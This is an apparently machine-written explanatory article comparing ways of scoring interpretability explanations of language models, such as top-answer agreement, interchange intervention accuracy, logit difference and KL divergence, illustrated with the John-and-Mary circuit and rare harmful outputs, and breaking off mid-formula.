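# Judging interpretability explanations by whole output distributions instead of the top answer

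## What an explanation predicts and how it is run

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. An explanation is a claim about which internal parts or variables produce a behaviour. Useful explanations are precise enough to predict the network's outputs, so researchers can test them by running the explanation and the network on the same prompt and comparing the results.

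A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. An explanation can predict the most likely continuation correctly and still be far off about the others. When testing an explanation, some researchers compare its predictions with the model's top answer only. Others compare the gap between two particular answers, the whole list of probabilities, or how the list changes when they alter something inside the network. The choice matters most when the behaviour of interest is improbable, because an explanation might account for nearly everything a model does and still miss one harmful reply in a thousand.

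### From scores to probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit, for that token coming next. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of all of them. For token i with logit z_i,

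p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)).

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" the logits are 2 for "Mary", 1 for "the" and 0 for "John". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, because every exponential grows by the same factor and the division cancels it. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. Here the logit for "Mary" is 2 higher than the logit for "John", so "Mary" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely, whatever the logit for "the" is.

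The output distribution is this full list of probabilities. To write text, a system has to pick one token from it, and the two basic methods are top-token decoding and sampling. Top-token decoding (also "greedy" decoding) always takes the most likely token, so the sentence above always ends in "Mary". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the sentence ends in "John" in about 9% of runs. The system appends the token and repeats the procedure for the next one. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so there is also a distribution over whole replies.

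Top-token decoding can hide much of what is in a model's output distribution. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models with safety training and had an automatic judge mark the replies. With top-token decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Repeating top-token decoding 10,000 times would not have revealed the additional harmful replies in the distribution, because it would return the same reply to a request every time.

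Users also can't always turn off sampling. According to Anthropic's release notes for developers, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if someone changes the sampling settings, so users can't switch these models to top-token decoding.

### Circuits, and how to run one

Much of the work on explanations uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. It has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Every component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The logits are computed from the final total. One can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another.

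A circuit is a subset of that graph which, according to the explanation, carries out some behaviour. The best-known example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced GPT-2 small's completion of the John-and-Mary sentence to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

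Such a subset does not run on its own. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that a component inside the circuit still needs input from components outside it, so something has to replace that input once the edges between them are removed. Replacing this outside activity is called ablation, and researchers do it in three main ways.

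- **Zero ablation** puts zeros in place of the activity.
- **Mean ablation** puts in the average activity over some reference set of prompts.
- **Resample ablation** puts in the activity that the same parts show on a different prompt.

Wang and colleagues tried zeros and got noisy results. They objected that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average activity of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Such an average keeps the information that a name belongs in that position but loses which name it should be. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) relay a further worry in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, that either replacement may push the network into a state that no real text would produce. Their own reason for preferring resampling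 is that more interpretability projects have used it.

In resample ablation, researchers first run the full model on a second prompt, similar to the original but without the feature that matters (with different names, for example), and store all its internal activations. They then run the model on the original prompt, but wherever a component receives input along an edge outside the circuit, they substitute the stored value. Applying a softmax to the final logits gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which can be compared directly with the full model's distribution.

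Faithfulness is how closely they match. Shi and colleagues define it generally as a measure of similarity or mismatch on a single prompt, averaged over a set of prompts. Their definition leaves the choice of measure open, and most of the disagreement is about which one to use. A faithfulness score also depends on the ablation. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *CircuitKIT* that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

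### Small algorithms and interchange interventions

Some explanations instead propose a small algorithm and match each of its variables to activity at some place in the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the sum at a certain location, and then adds z. Correct totals cannot establish this, because a network that added y and z first would produce the same ones.

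An interchange intervention tests the explanation by running the network on one input (the base) while setting some internal values to those it has on another input (the source). Suppose the source is 4, 5, 6 and the base is 1, 2, 3, for which the network normally outputs 6. We record the activity at the location in question while the network runs on the source, then overwrite that location with the recorded activity while it runs on the base. If the location holds x + y, it now holds 9, the network adds 3, and the output is 12.

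One success of this kind proves little, because with these numbers a location that held y + z would also lead to 12 (5 + 6 is 11, and the network would add 1). A source of 4, 5, 7 separates the two hypotheses, because x + y still leads to 12 while y + z leads to 13. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the algorithm and the network to agree for every pair of inputs. Large networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later and more general treatment of the theory, uses this measure to quantify approximate matches.

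An interchange intervention is mechanically the same operation as a resample ablation, and Heimersheim and Nanda list both as names for activation patching. Researchers use ablation to overwrite parts that the explanation leaves out, hoping that the behaviour survives, but they use interchange interventions to overwrite a part that is central to the explanation, expecting one specific change.

The two kinds of explanation also differ in what they predict. A circuit always produces a full output distribution. The adding algorithm produces only the number 12, so anyone judging it by its distribution must first extend it to assign probabilities.

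### Three tasks that recur

The same three tasks recur in this literature, largely because researchers had already worked out circuits for them by hand. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes them as standard for benchmarking circuit discovery, though the hand-made circuits are an imperfect reference. *PAHQ* (2025), which presents a way to speed up the search for circuits, also uses them.

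In indirect object identification, the John-and-Mary task, the right answer is the name of the person who receives the milk. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. Much of the rest presumably goes to words that are neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task in a more recent run.

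The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 32 is right, so no single token is the correct answer. Hanna and colleagues score the model by the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averages 0.817 on a scale from −1 to 1. The probability of valid endings drops some 15 to 20 years after the starting year. For the ablation, they change the starting year to one that ends in 01, which keeps the sentence intact but makes almost any ending valid.

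Docstring completion uses Python code and a model smaller than GPT-2 small. A docstring is the note inside a function that describes its arguments. In Conmy and colleagues' example, the function takes the arguments `files, obj, state, size, shape, option`. The docstring describes `state`, then `size`, and breaks off where the next name belongs, so the right continuation is `shape`.

### A running example

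These tasks are harmless, and each has a clear rule for what counts as correct. Questions to a chatbot are rarely like that. In this invented case, a model has four possible replies to an ordinary prompt: a direct answer (A), a hedged answer (B), a refusal (C) and a harmful answer (D). Three rival explanations predict the following probabilities.

| Reply | Model | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 |
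|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct answer | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.6006 |
| B, hedged answer | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.3003 |
| C, refusal | 0.099 | 0.019 | 0.339 | 0.099099 |
| D, harmful answer | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Explanation 1 predicts too many direct answers and too few hedges and refusals. Explanation 2 predicts more than three times as many refusals as the model gives. Explanation 3 keeps the model's proportions among A, B and C, but it gives the harmful answer a probability of one in a million, while the model's is one in a thousand. The discussion of each criterion will use these same numbers.

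### Rare outputs and rare prompts

Reply D is a rare output, meaning an improbable reply to an ordinary prompt. Someone asks which cleaning product to use on a bathroom floor. The model gives sound advice 999 times in a thousand, but once it recommends mixing two products that together give off a poisonous gas.

A rare prompt is an input that is uncommon in the test set and on which the model behaves unusually. Wang and colleagues used their own circuit to design such prompts. The model relies on detecting the repeated name, so they repeated the other name too, by inserting a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. GPT-2 small rated the wrong name above the right one on 0.7% of their ordinary prompts and 23.4% of the prompts with these insertions. A test set made from the original templates would contain no prompts of this kind, and Wang and colleagues say their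 analysis does not fully explain what happens on them.

A rare output and a rare prompt can produce a given answer equally often. Suppose one model gives D with probability 0.001 on every prompt, and another gives D with certainty on one prompt in a thousand and never otherwise. Both give D on one request in a thousand, but catching the problem takes different tests. A tester can detect the rare output with almost any prompt by looking far below the top answer. Checking the top answer is enough to detect the rare prompt, but only if the test includes it.

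Angell and colleagues make the same distinction between the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs. They observe that safety evaluations have mostly varied the inputs while taking one or a few replies to each, although real failures can involve both distributions. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful reply to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 paraphrases of the question, the estimate was 28%.

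At a rate of one in a thousand, a system that answers a million requests a day gives about a thousand harmful replies daily, whereas anyone who trusted Explanation 3 would expect one. Ordinary testing can easily miss the difference, because a hundred sampled replies would contain no harmful one about 90% of the time, and a thousand would contain none about 37% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same mismatch between testing and use at full scale, where evaluation sets of hundreds or thousands of queries are used to assess systems that process billions a day. Even the one-in-a-million rate of Explanation 3 would mean a thousand harmful replies for every billion requests.

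## Agreement on the top answer

The simplest way to compare an explanation with a model is to check whether they rank the same answer first. Top-answer agreement is the share of test prompts on which they do. For prompts x_1 to x_N, with p for the model's probabilities and q for the explanation's,

agreement = (1/N) × Σ_i 1[argmax q(·|x_i) = argmax p(·|x_i)].

Argmax picks the answer with the highest probability, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit's error as one minus the share of matches.

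Accuracy on the task differs from agreement with the model, because it compares the explanation's answer with the correct answer instead of the model's. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 prompts. A perfect explanation is also right on those 80 and makes the model's own mistakes on the other 20. A circuit that is right on all 100 solves the task better than the model but explains it worse, since it agrees with the model on only 80 and leaves out whatever causes the model's mistakes. A circuit that also scores 80 but fails on 20 different prompts agrees with the model on only 60. Accuracy and agreement coincide only when the model makes no mistakes, as in the tiny networks that Méloux and colleagues trained. In other models, mistakes are usually a minority of the answers, so an explanation can fail to reproduce most of them and still have high overall agreement. This is a reason to measure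 agreement on the mistakes separately.

### The same comparison after an intervention

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) applies this test to explanations that propose an algorithm. Let A(b, s) be the algorithm's answer on base input b when one of its variables takes the value it has on source input s. Let N(b, s) be the network's top answer after the matching swap of internal activity. With n inputs,

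IIA = (1/n²) × Σ_b Σ_s 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)].

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the general version of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which allows several sources at once. Even with one source, a thousand inputs make a million base-source pairs, so in practice researchers estimate IIA from a random sample.

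The same paper includes a tiny network that answers every ordinary input correctly but still fails an interchange intervention. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive. The hypothesis is that h1 stores the first input and h2 the second. If so, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's h1 with the source's should give "true". But h1 becomes 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94, and their sum is less than 1.8, so the network answers "false". This is the only one of the 16 base-source pairs for h1 that fails, so IIA is 94%. The average doesn't show that the failure is confined to one combination, so it can help to sort inputs by whether the interventions on them succeed.

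The hypothesis is nearly right, because h1 and h2 are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap the value and redo the rotation, every intervention succeeds. IIA therefore always depends on how we map the algorithm's variables to the network's activity. Geiger and colleagues find such rotations automatically with a method called distributed alignment search.

### When the top answer is enough

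When a model always outputs its most likely token, users never see differences in the probabilities of lower-ranked tokens, so one could reasonably ignore them. Even then, the comparison should cover whole replies, because an explanation that predicts each token correctly 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of matching an entire 100-token reply, if its mistakes are independent.

The criterion also suits yes-or-no questions. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which changes one component at a time to see what matters, from confirmatory patching, which ablates everything outside a proposed circuit at once. The circuit passes if the model was supposed to answer "Mary" and still does.

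Finally, many explanations, like the adding algorithm, predict no probabilities. One can treat that algorithm as if it put all its probability on 12, as Geiger and colleagues do with theirs when they search for rotations. They minimise the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the predicted answer. If the network gives 12 a probability of 0.7, the cross-entropy is 0.36, even if the algorithm describes the computation exactly. This penalty comes from the network's uncertainty, which the algorithm was never meant to describe, and measuring top-answer agreement avoids it.

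A mismatch on the top answer is a real difference in behaviour, so a low score is good evidence against an explanation, but a high score is much weaker evidence for it.

### What a match leaves open

In the running example, the model and all three explanations rank the direct answer (A) first, so all three score 100%. A fourth explanation with probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 would also score 100%, although it predicts a harmful answer (D) in almost a quarter of replies. On this prompt, the criterion can detect an error about D only if an explanation ranks D first, and adding similar prompts won't help. It can still detect that an explanation fails on a rare prompt if the test includes that prompt.

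The criterion can also be too strict. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 45.1% and 44.9%, and the explanation swaps them, the explanation counts as a complete failure, even though someone who sampled replies from both distributions could hardly tell them apart.

### Thresholds

The top answer changes only when another answer overtakes it, and this distorts judgements about which components of a network matter. Suppose the right name leads the wrong one by 3.5 in logits. Four components each add 1 to that lead, and the rest of the network subtracts 0.5. Removing any one of the four leaves a lead of 2.5 and the same answer, so each looks irrelevant. Removing them one after another reduces the lead to 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and then −0.5. Only the last removal changes the answer, so that component looks like the only cause, although all four contribute equally and a different order would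 have made a different one look responsible.

Backup components make this worse. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that do little until another head stops working and then partly take over. They cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% usually still shows in the logits, but it may well be too small to change the answer. (If either of two components were fully sufficient on its own, removing one would change nothing at all, and no comparison of outputs would detect it.)

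Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) quantified the problem in GPT-2 small in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They looked for where the model represents the order of the two names in the John-and-Mary task. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in that order and copied activity from one to the other, either for a whole component or along a single direction, a particular weighted combination of the component's values. A successful patch should make the model name the wrong person, and interchange accuracy is the share of patches that do this. Their main measure, fractional logit difference decrease, is the share of the right name's lead in logits that the patch removes, so at 100% the two names are tied.

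| What they patched | Share of the lead removed | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The single direction in the MLP removes almost half of the top answer's logit lead, but its interchange accuracy is only 4.2%, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would probably dismiss it. Makelov and colleagues preferred the logit measure for this reason. Circuits often contain several components that send the same signal, and three with an effect of this size would together reliably change the answer. In any model that picks a top answer, the answer changes only once its lead is gone.

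The direction in their example was not part of how the model normally does the task. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the right name's lead. According to Makelov and colleagues, the direction combines a part that varies with the order of the names but cannot affect the output with a part that can affect the output but normally stays about the same. Swapping values along the direction makes the second part vary with the first. When they removed the first part, the effect dropped to 13.5%. The logit measure detected a real effect that interchange accuracy almost missed, but the intervention itself created most of that effect. Méloux and colleagues recount that Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation is still useful because it lets people predict and control what the model does.

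### How small errors guarantee the same answer

If an explanation's logits are all close to the network's, its top answer should usually match too. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) proves a version of this. The paper shrinks a network by replacing some internal units with constants or with weighted sums of the remaining units, then uses interchange interventions to test the smaller network as an explanation of the larger one.

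Suppose that after an intervention the network's top answer leads by a margin m, and that the explanation gets every logit right to within ε. At worst it puts the top answer ε too low and the runner-up ε too high, which narrows the lead by 2ε. A different top answer is therefore possible only if the margin was 2ε or less, or if some logit is off by more than ε:

P(different top answer) ≤ P(m ≤ 2ε) + P(largest logit error > ε).

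Let D be the expected squared logit error, summed over all answers. The square of the largest error cannot exceed that sum, and by Markov's inequality a non-negative quantity with average D exceeds ε² at most D/ε² of the time. The last term is therefore at most D/ε². If the margin is always at least γ, we can let ε approach γ/2, which makes the other term zero and gives

IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/γ².

With a margin of γ = 2 and an error of D = 0.1, IIA is at least 0.9. With the same error, the lower bound drops to 0.6 at a margin of 1 and to −0.6 at a margin of 0.5, which guarantees nothing because IIA cannot be negative. Asiaee describes this as unavoidable, since even a tiny error can change the top answer near a tie.

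The converse of the theorem is false, because an explanation can have the same top answer as the model and still have a large error. In the earlier prompt, the model gave "Mary", "the" and "John" logits of 2, 1 and 0. An explanation that gives them logits of 20, 10 and 0 has the same top answer, but it gives "Mary" a probability of 0.99995 instead of 0.665, and its squared error is 18² + 9² = 405. Multiplying the model's logits by larger numbers increases the error without limit, while agreement stays at 100%.

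The same holds for the running example. If we use the logarithm of each probability as its logit, the squared errors of Explanations 1, 2 and 3 are 4.6, 1.7 and 47.7. Nearly all of Explanation 3's error comes from the harmful answer, whose logit is 6.9 too low. Squared logit error gives every reply the same weight, however improbable, so Explanation 3 scores by far the worst, even though top-answer agreement can't distinguish the three explanations.

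Asiaee's experiments show how much the measures can differ. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee kept 384 of the 512 units in one layer, then only 256. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 0.981 to 0.980, while IIA fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Both measures count only top answers, so the larger drop in IIA came from testing the network under interventions. KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, rose from 0.035 to 0.578.

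IIA, which compares top answers, and KL divergence, which compares whole distributions, can disagree about which of two explanations is better. When Asiaee kept only 64 or 128 units, replacing each missing unit with a weighted sum of others gave a higher IIA but a worse KL divergence than replacing it with a constant, in all eight settings tested. In one setting, IIA improved by 0.05 while the divergence increased by 1.18.

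Counting top answers also discards statistical information. Asiaee compared two ways of choosing which 256 units to keep, over ten training runs with 2,000 interventions each. The difference in IIA was 0.006, too small to distinguish from chance. The difference in KL divergence on the same interventions was clearly significant.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Geiger and colleagues searched only for mappings that were rotations, but the definition of IIA doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if mappings can be arbitrarily flexible, then under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped with perfect IIA onto any network that solves the task.

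Two of the assumptions matter most. Different inputs must always produce different activity in every layer, and for each possible answer, every layer must have some pattern of activity that leads to it. Roughly, the activity then identifies the input completely, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can determine which inputs were used in the intervention and insert whatever activity leads to the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

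Their experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that cannot do the task. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and tested a simple algorithm that tracks the order of the names in the John-and-Mary task. With a flexible mapping, they reached 100% IIA on untrained models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping had nearly perfect IIA from the start. The IIA of linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

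A finding about where a network does its computation also disappeared with flexible mappings. In another task, a network must classify two pairs of objects as alike or not, where alike means that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Geiger and colleagues had trained a three-layer network on this task and found that rotations reached an IIA of up to 100% in the first layer but only about 50%, which is chance, in the third. This suggested that the network compares the objects in each pair early and that the two results are no longer separately available later. With flexible mappings, Sutter and colleagues got almost perfect scores in every layer.

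An earlier experiment by Geiger and colleagues hinted at the problem. They ran their rotation search on networks with random weights, and IIA stayed at chance when the networks were small but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Even a restricted mapping can score above chance if the network has enough random structure.

Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise between banning flexible mappings and allowing them. A ban could hide a correct explanation, because networks may well store some information in non-linear ways, but allowing them makes a perfect score meaningless. Asiaee avoids this problem by fixing the mapping in advance, which is possible there because the explanation is built from the network's own units. Testing on new data also helps, since IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on names absent from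 its training data.

### Many explanations with perfect scores

Even without elaborate mappings, a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough that they could try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. For each circuit, they found on average about 536 consistent ways to label the neurons as logic gates.

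They also searched in the other direction, from an algorithm to a place in the network where it fits. One can compute XOR as "x or y, but not both" or as "x and not y, or y and not x", among other ways. For two candidate algorithms, they found 159 different mappings with a perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another about what the network computes or where.

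The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping of an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers but still left multiple interpretations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently from these toy networks, but they argue that someone would have to show why.

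Geiger and colleagues found a mild version of this in a real language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. They obtained a perfect IIA for the hypothesis that one part of layer 9 stores whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". They then searched further and split the same part into two pieces that stored the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The model was apparently storing the words there rather than the relation between them.

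Comparing whole distributions would reduce the number of explanations, though probably not to one. Two of the 85 XOR circuits may agree on every answer but differ greatly in confidence, and comparing their distributions would separate them. Méloux and colleagues mention KL divergence as an alternative measure of circuit error, but they did not count how many circuits it would rule out. KL divergence could not separate the roughly 536 interpretations of a single circuit, because they all describe the same circuit and therefore share its outputs.

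A small network from Makelov and colleagues shows the limit of comparing outputs most clearly. It copies its input x to two hidden units, leaves a third at zero, and outputs one of the copies plus twice the third unit. The other copy has no effect on the output. Suppose the network runs on a base input and a source input, and the source's value is patched into the base run along a direction that combines the unused copy with the third unit. The output then changes from the base's value to exactly the source's. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the third unit becomes 2 and the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Patching the copy that the network uses also gives 5. The two patches give identical outputs for every pair of inputs, so no comparison of outputs, however detailed, can distinguish the two explanations. Makelov and colleagues say that in a network this simple the distinction depends partly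 on how one describes the hidden layer, but they found similar behaviour in GPT-2 small, where they think it does not.

Flexible mappings would probably also score well if the measure compared whole output distributions. Sutter and colleagues reported IIA, but they trained their mappings by minimising cross-entropy, which keeps raising the probability of the predicted answer even after that answer ranks first. Matching a whole distribution would be harder. But for any distribution that the network already produces on some prompt, each layer has activity that leads to it, and a flexible enough mapping could learn to insert that activity. Restricting the mapping beforehand, or testing it on names that were not used in training, addresses this problem more directly than a finer score does.

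## The logit difference between chosen answers

Top-answer agreement changes only when a different answer takes the lead. To detect smaller changes, many researchers choose two answers beforehand and measure the gap between their logits. For answers a and b with logits z_a and z_b and probabilities p_a and p_b,

LD(a, b) = z_a − z_b = log(p_a / p_b).

The two forms are equal because the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" in the earlier prompt is 2. Replies of several tokens have no single pair of logits to compare, but the log of the ratio of the replies' probabilities can be used instead.

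A logit difference is hard to judge alone, because a lead of 2 may be nearly all that one model achieves and a small part of what another does. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore rescale it. Write m(N) for the full network's average logit difference, m(∅) for the average when every component is ablated, and m(C) for the circuit's average. Then

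recovery = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

A circuit scores 0 if its average logit difference is no larger than the ablated network's, and 1, or 100%, if it matches the full model's.

Zero recovery corresponds to the ablated network's logit difference, which is usually not a tie between the two answers. If the replacement activity comes from a prompt with the names swapped, the ablated network prefers the wrong name. In *Beyond Patching* (2026), a working circuit is accordingly expected to have a positive logit difference on the original prompt and a negative one on the altered prompt. Suppose the full model's difference is 3 and the ablated network's is −3. A circuit that gives both names equal logits then has a recovery of 50%, and a circuit with 80% recovery favors the correct name by only 1.8. Scores can also fall below zero, and Seth and colleagues report them as they are because the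 sign is informative. A different ablation would change the baseline and therefore every score.

### Why logits

Heimersheim and Nanda argue for the logit difference because the logits are a roughly linear function of the residual stream (the final normalisation step makes this inexact). The difference between Mary's logit and John's is therefore roughly a sum of contributions, one from each component. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name, here John, by 1 adds 1 to this difference, whatever the other components contribute.

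The same contribution can look large or negligible when measured in probability. With only two possible answers, adding 2 to the logit of one of them can raise its probability from 0.27 to 0.73, or from 0.990 to 0.999 if it was already very likely. The log probability of the right answer also changes little when that answer is already very likely, because it can't rise above zero. The logit difference rises by 2 from either starting point, which is also why it gives equal credit to the four equal components in the earlier example.

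Choosing the contrast also lets researchers exclude effects they aren't studying. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of every name. In the earlier prompt, the logits of "Mary", "the" and "John" become 3, 1 and 1, and Mary's probability rises from 0.665 to 0.787, but the logit difference between the names stays at 2. Ignoring this head is right when studying how the model chooses between the two names, but not when studying what it will write. On the benchmark's prompts, for example, Llama-3.1-8B always gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, but the right name was its top token only 71% of the time.

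Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that damage to the model can raise the score. The logit difference grows when the right answer's logit rises or the wrong one's falls. On an altered prompt, the wrong name starts out more probable, so a patch that scrambles the model's computation and pushes all answers towards equal probability lowers the wrong name more than the right one. On the scale from −3 to 3, a patch that reduced the model to guessing would bring the difference to 0, which counts as 50% recovery, without restoring any information about who gets the milk. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' logits or log probabilities separately. The probability of the right answer is less prone to this error, because a broken model rarely gives any particular name a high probability.

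### The head that probability missed

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the main early comparison of metrics in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They took 500 John-and-Mary prompts and made an altered version of each by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which reverses the right answer. They ran GPT-2 small on the altered prompt, restored one attention head's activity from the original prompt, and measured how far the output moved back towards the original answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average over all heads, and used Wang and colleagues' circuit as the reference.

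The metrics gave mostly the same results. Probability, logit difference and KL divergence each detected three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer, then head), make the model worse at the task by lowering the right name's logit. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both, but probability missed 11.10.

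On the altered prompts, the original answer's average probability was only 0.03, so no head could reduce it by more than 0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a negative head had to reduce the probability by at least 0.027 to be detected. Head 11.10 was missed because it reduced the probability by 0.022, even though that was a cut of almost a factor of four, from 0.03 to about 0.008.

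Zhang and Nanda then varied the starting probability. When they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and they could detect the two negative heads with the logit difference but not with the probability metric. When they instead added random noise to the repeated name's input, the original answer kept a probability of 0.13, and the probability metric was enough to detect both heads. The same arithmetic applies to rare outputs. Explanation 3 in the running example gives the harmful answer a thousandth of its true probability, but the error in probability is only 0.000999.

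The metric can also change where a behaviour seems to be located. For factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda restored the activity of MLPs in GPT-2 XL at different tokens of the subject. The effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference, advised against probability, and considered KL divergence reasonable. But some of the misses were unrelated to the metric. Logit difference and probability each found only one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they altered the first two names instead of the third, almost every method found all three heads. Heimersheim and Nanda later advised computing several metrics, since this takes little computation once the model has run, and trusting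 the logit difference most if the metrics disagree.

Both papers are now old, and Zhang and Nanda's experiments used models of at most 6 billion parameters, but the recommendation has lasted. Mueller and colleagues adopted the logit difference based on Zhang and Nanda's evidence, though they noted that no choice is perfect. Seth and colleagues use it by default to find circuits, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still describes it as generally recommended. However, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses a difference in probabilities and lists logit difference and KL divergence as alternatives.

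Newer evidence doesn't clearly favour any of the three metrics. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked how often each metric ranks the worse of two equally large circuits higher, where "worse" mostly means matching fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. For automatically discovered circuits in ordinary language models, logit difference did so in 16.4% of pairs, probability difference in 17.6% and KL divergence in 18.0%. Because the study judges circuits by the top answer, it gives little evidence about which metric best detects errors further down the distribution.

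### Scoring circuits of every size

A larger circuit can usually recover more of the behaviour, so a recovery score is hard to interpret without the circuit's size. Mueller and colleagues therefore test a series of circuits of different sizes. Their benchmark covers four models and four kinds of task, including the John-and-Mary task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt has a fixed altered version, and the logit difference is between the right answers to the two versions.

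A discovery method first gives each connection in the model an importance score. The benchmark then builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of connections and calculates recovery for each. Plotting recovery against size gives a curve, from which Mueller and colleagues calculate two numbers. If f(k) is the recovery of the circuit with a share k of the connections,

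CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k from 0 to 1.

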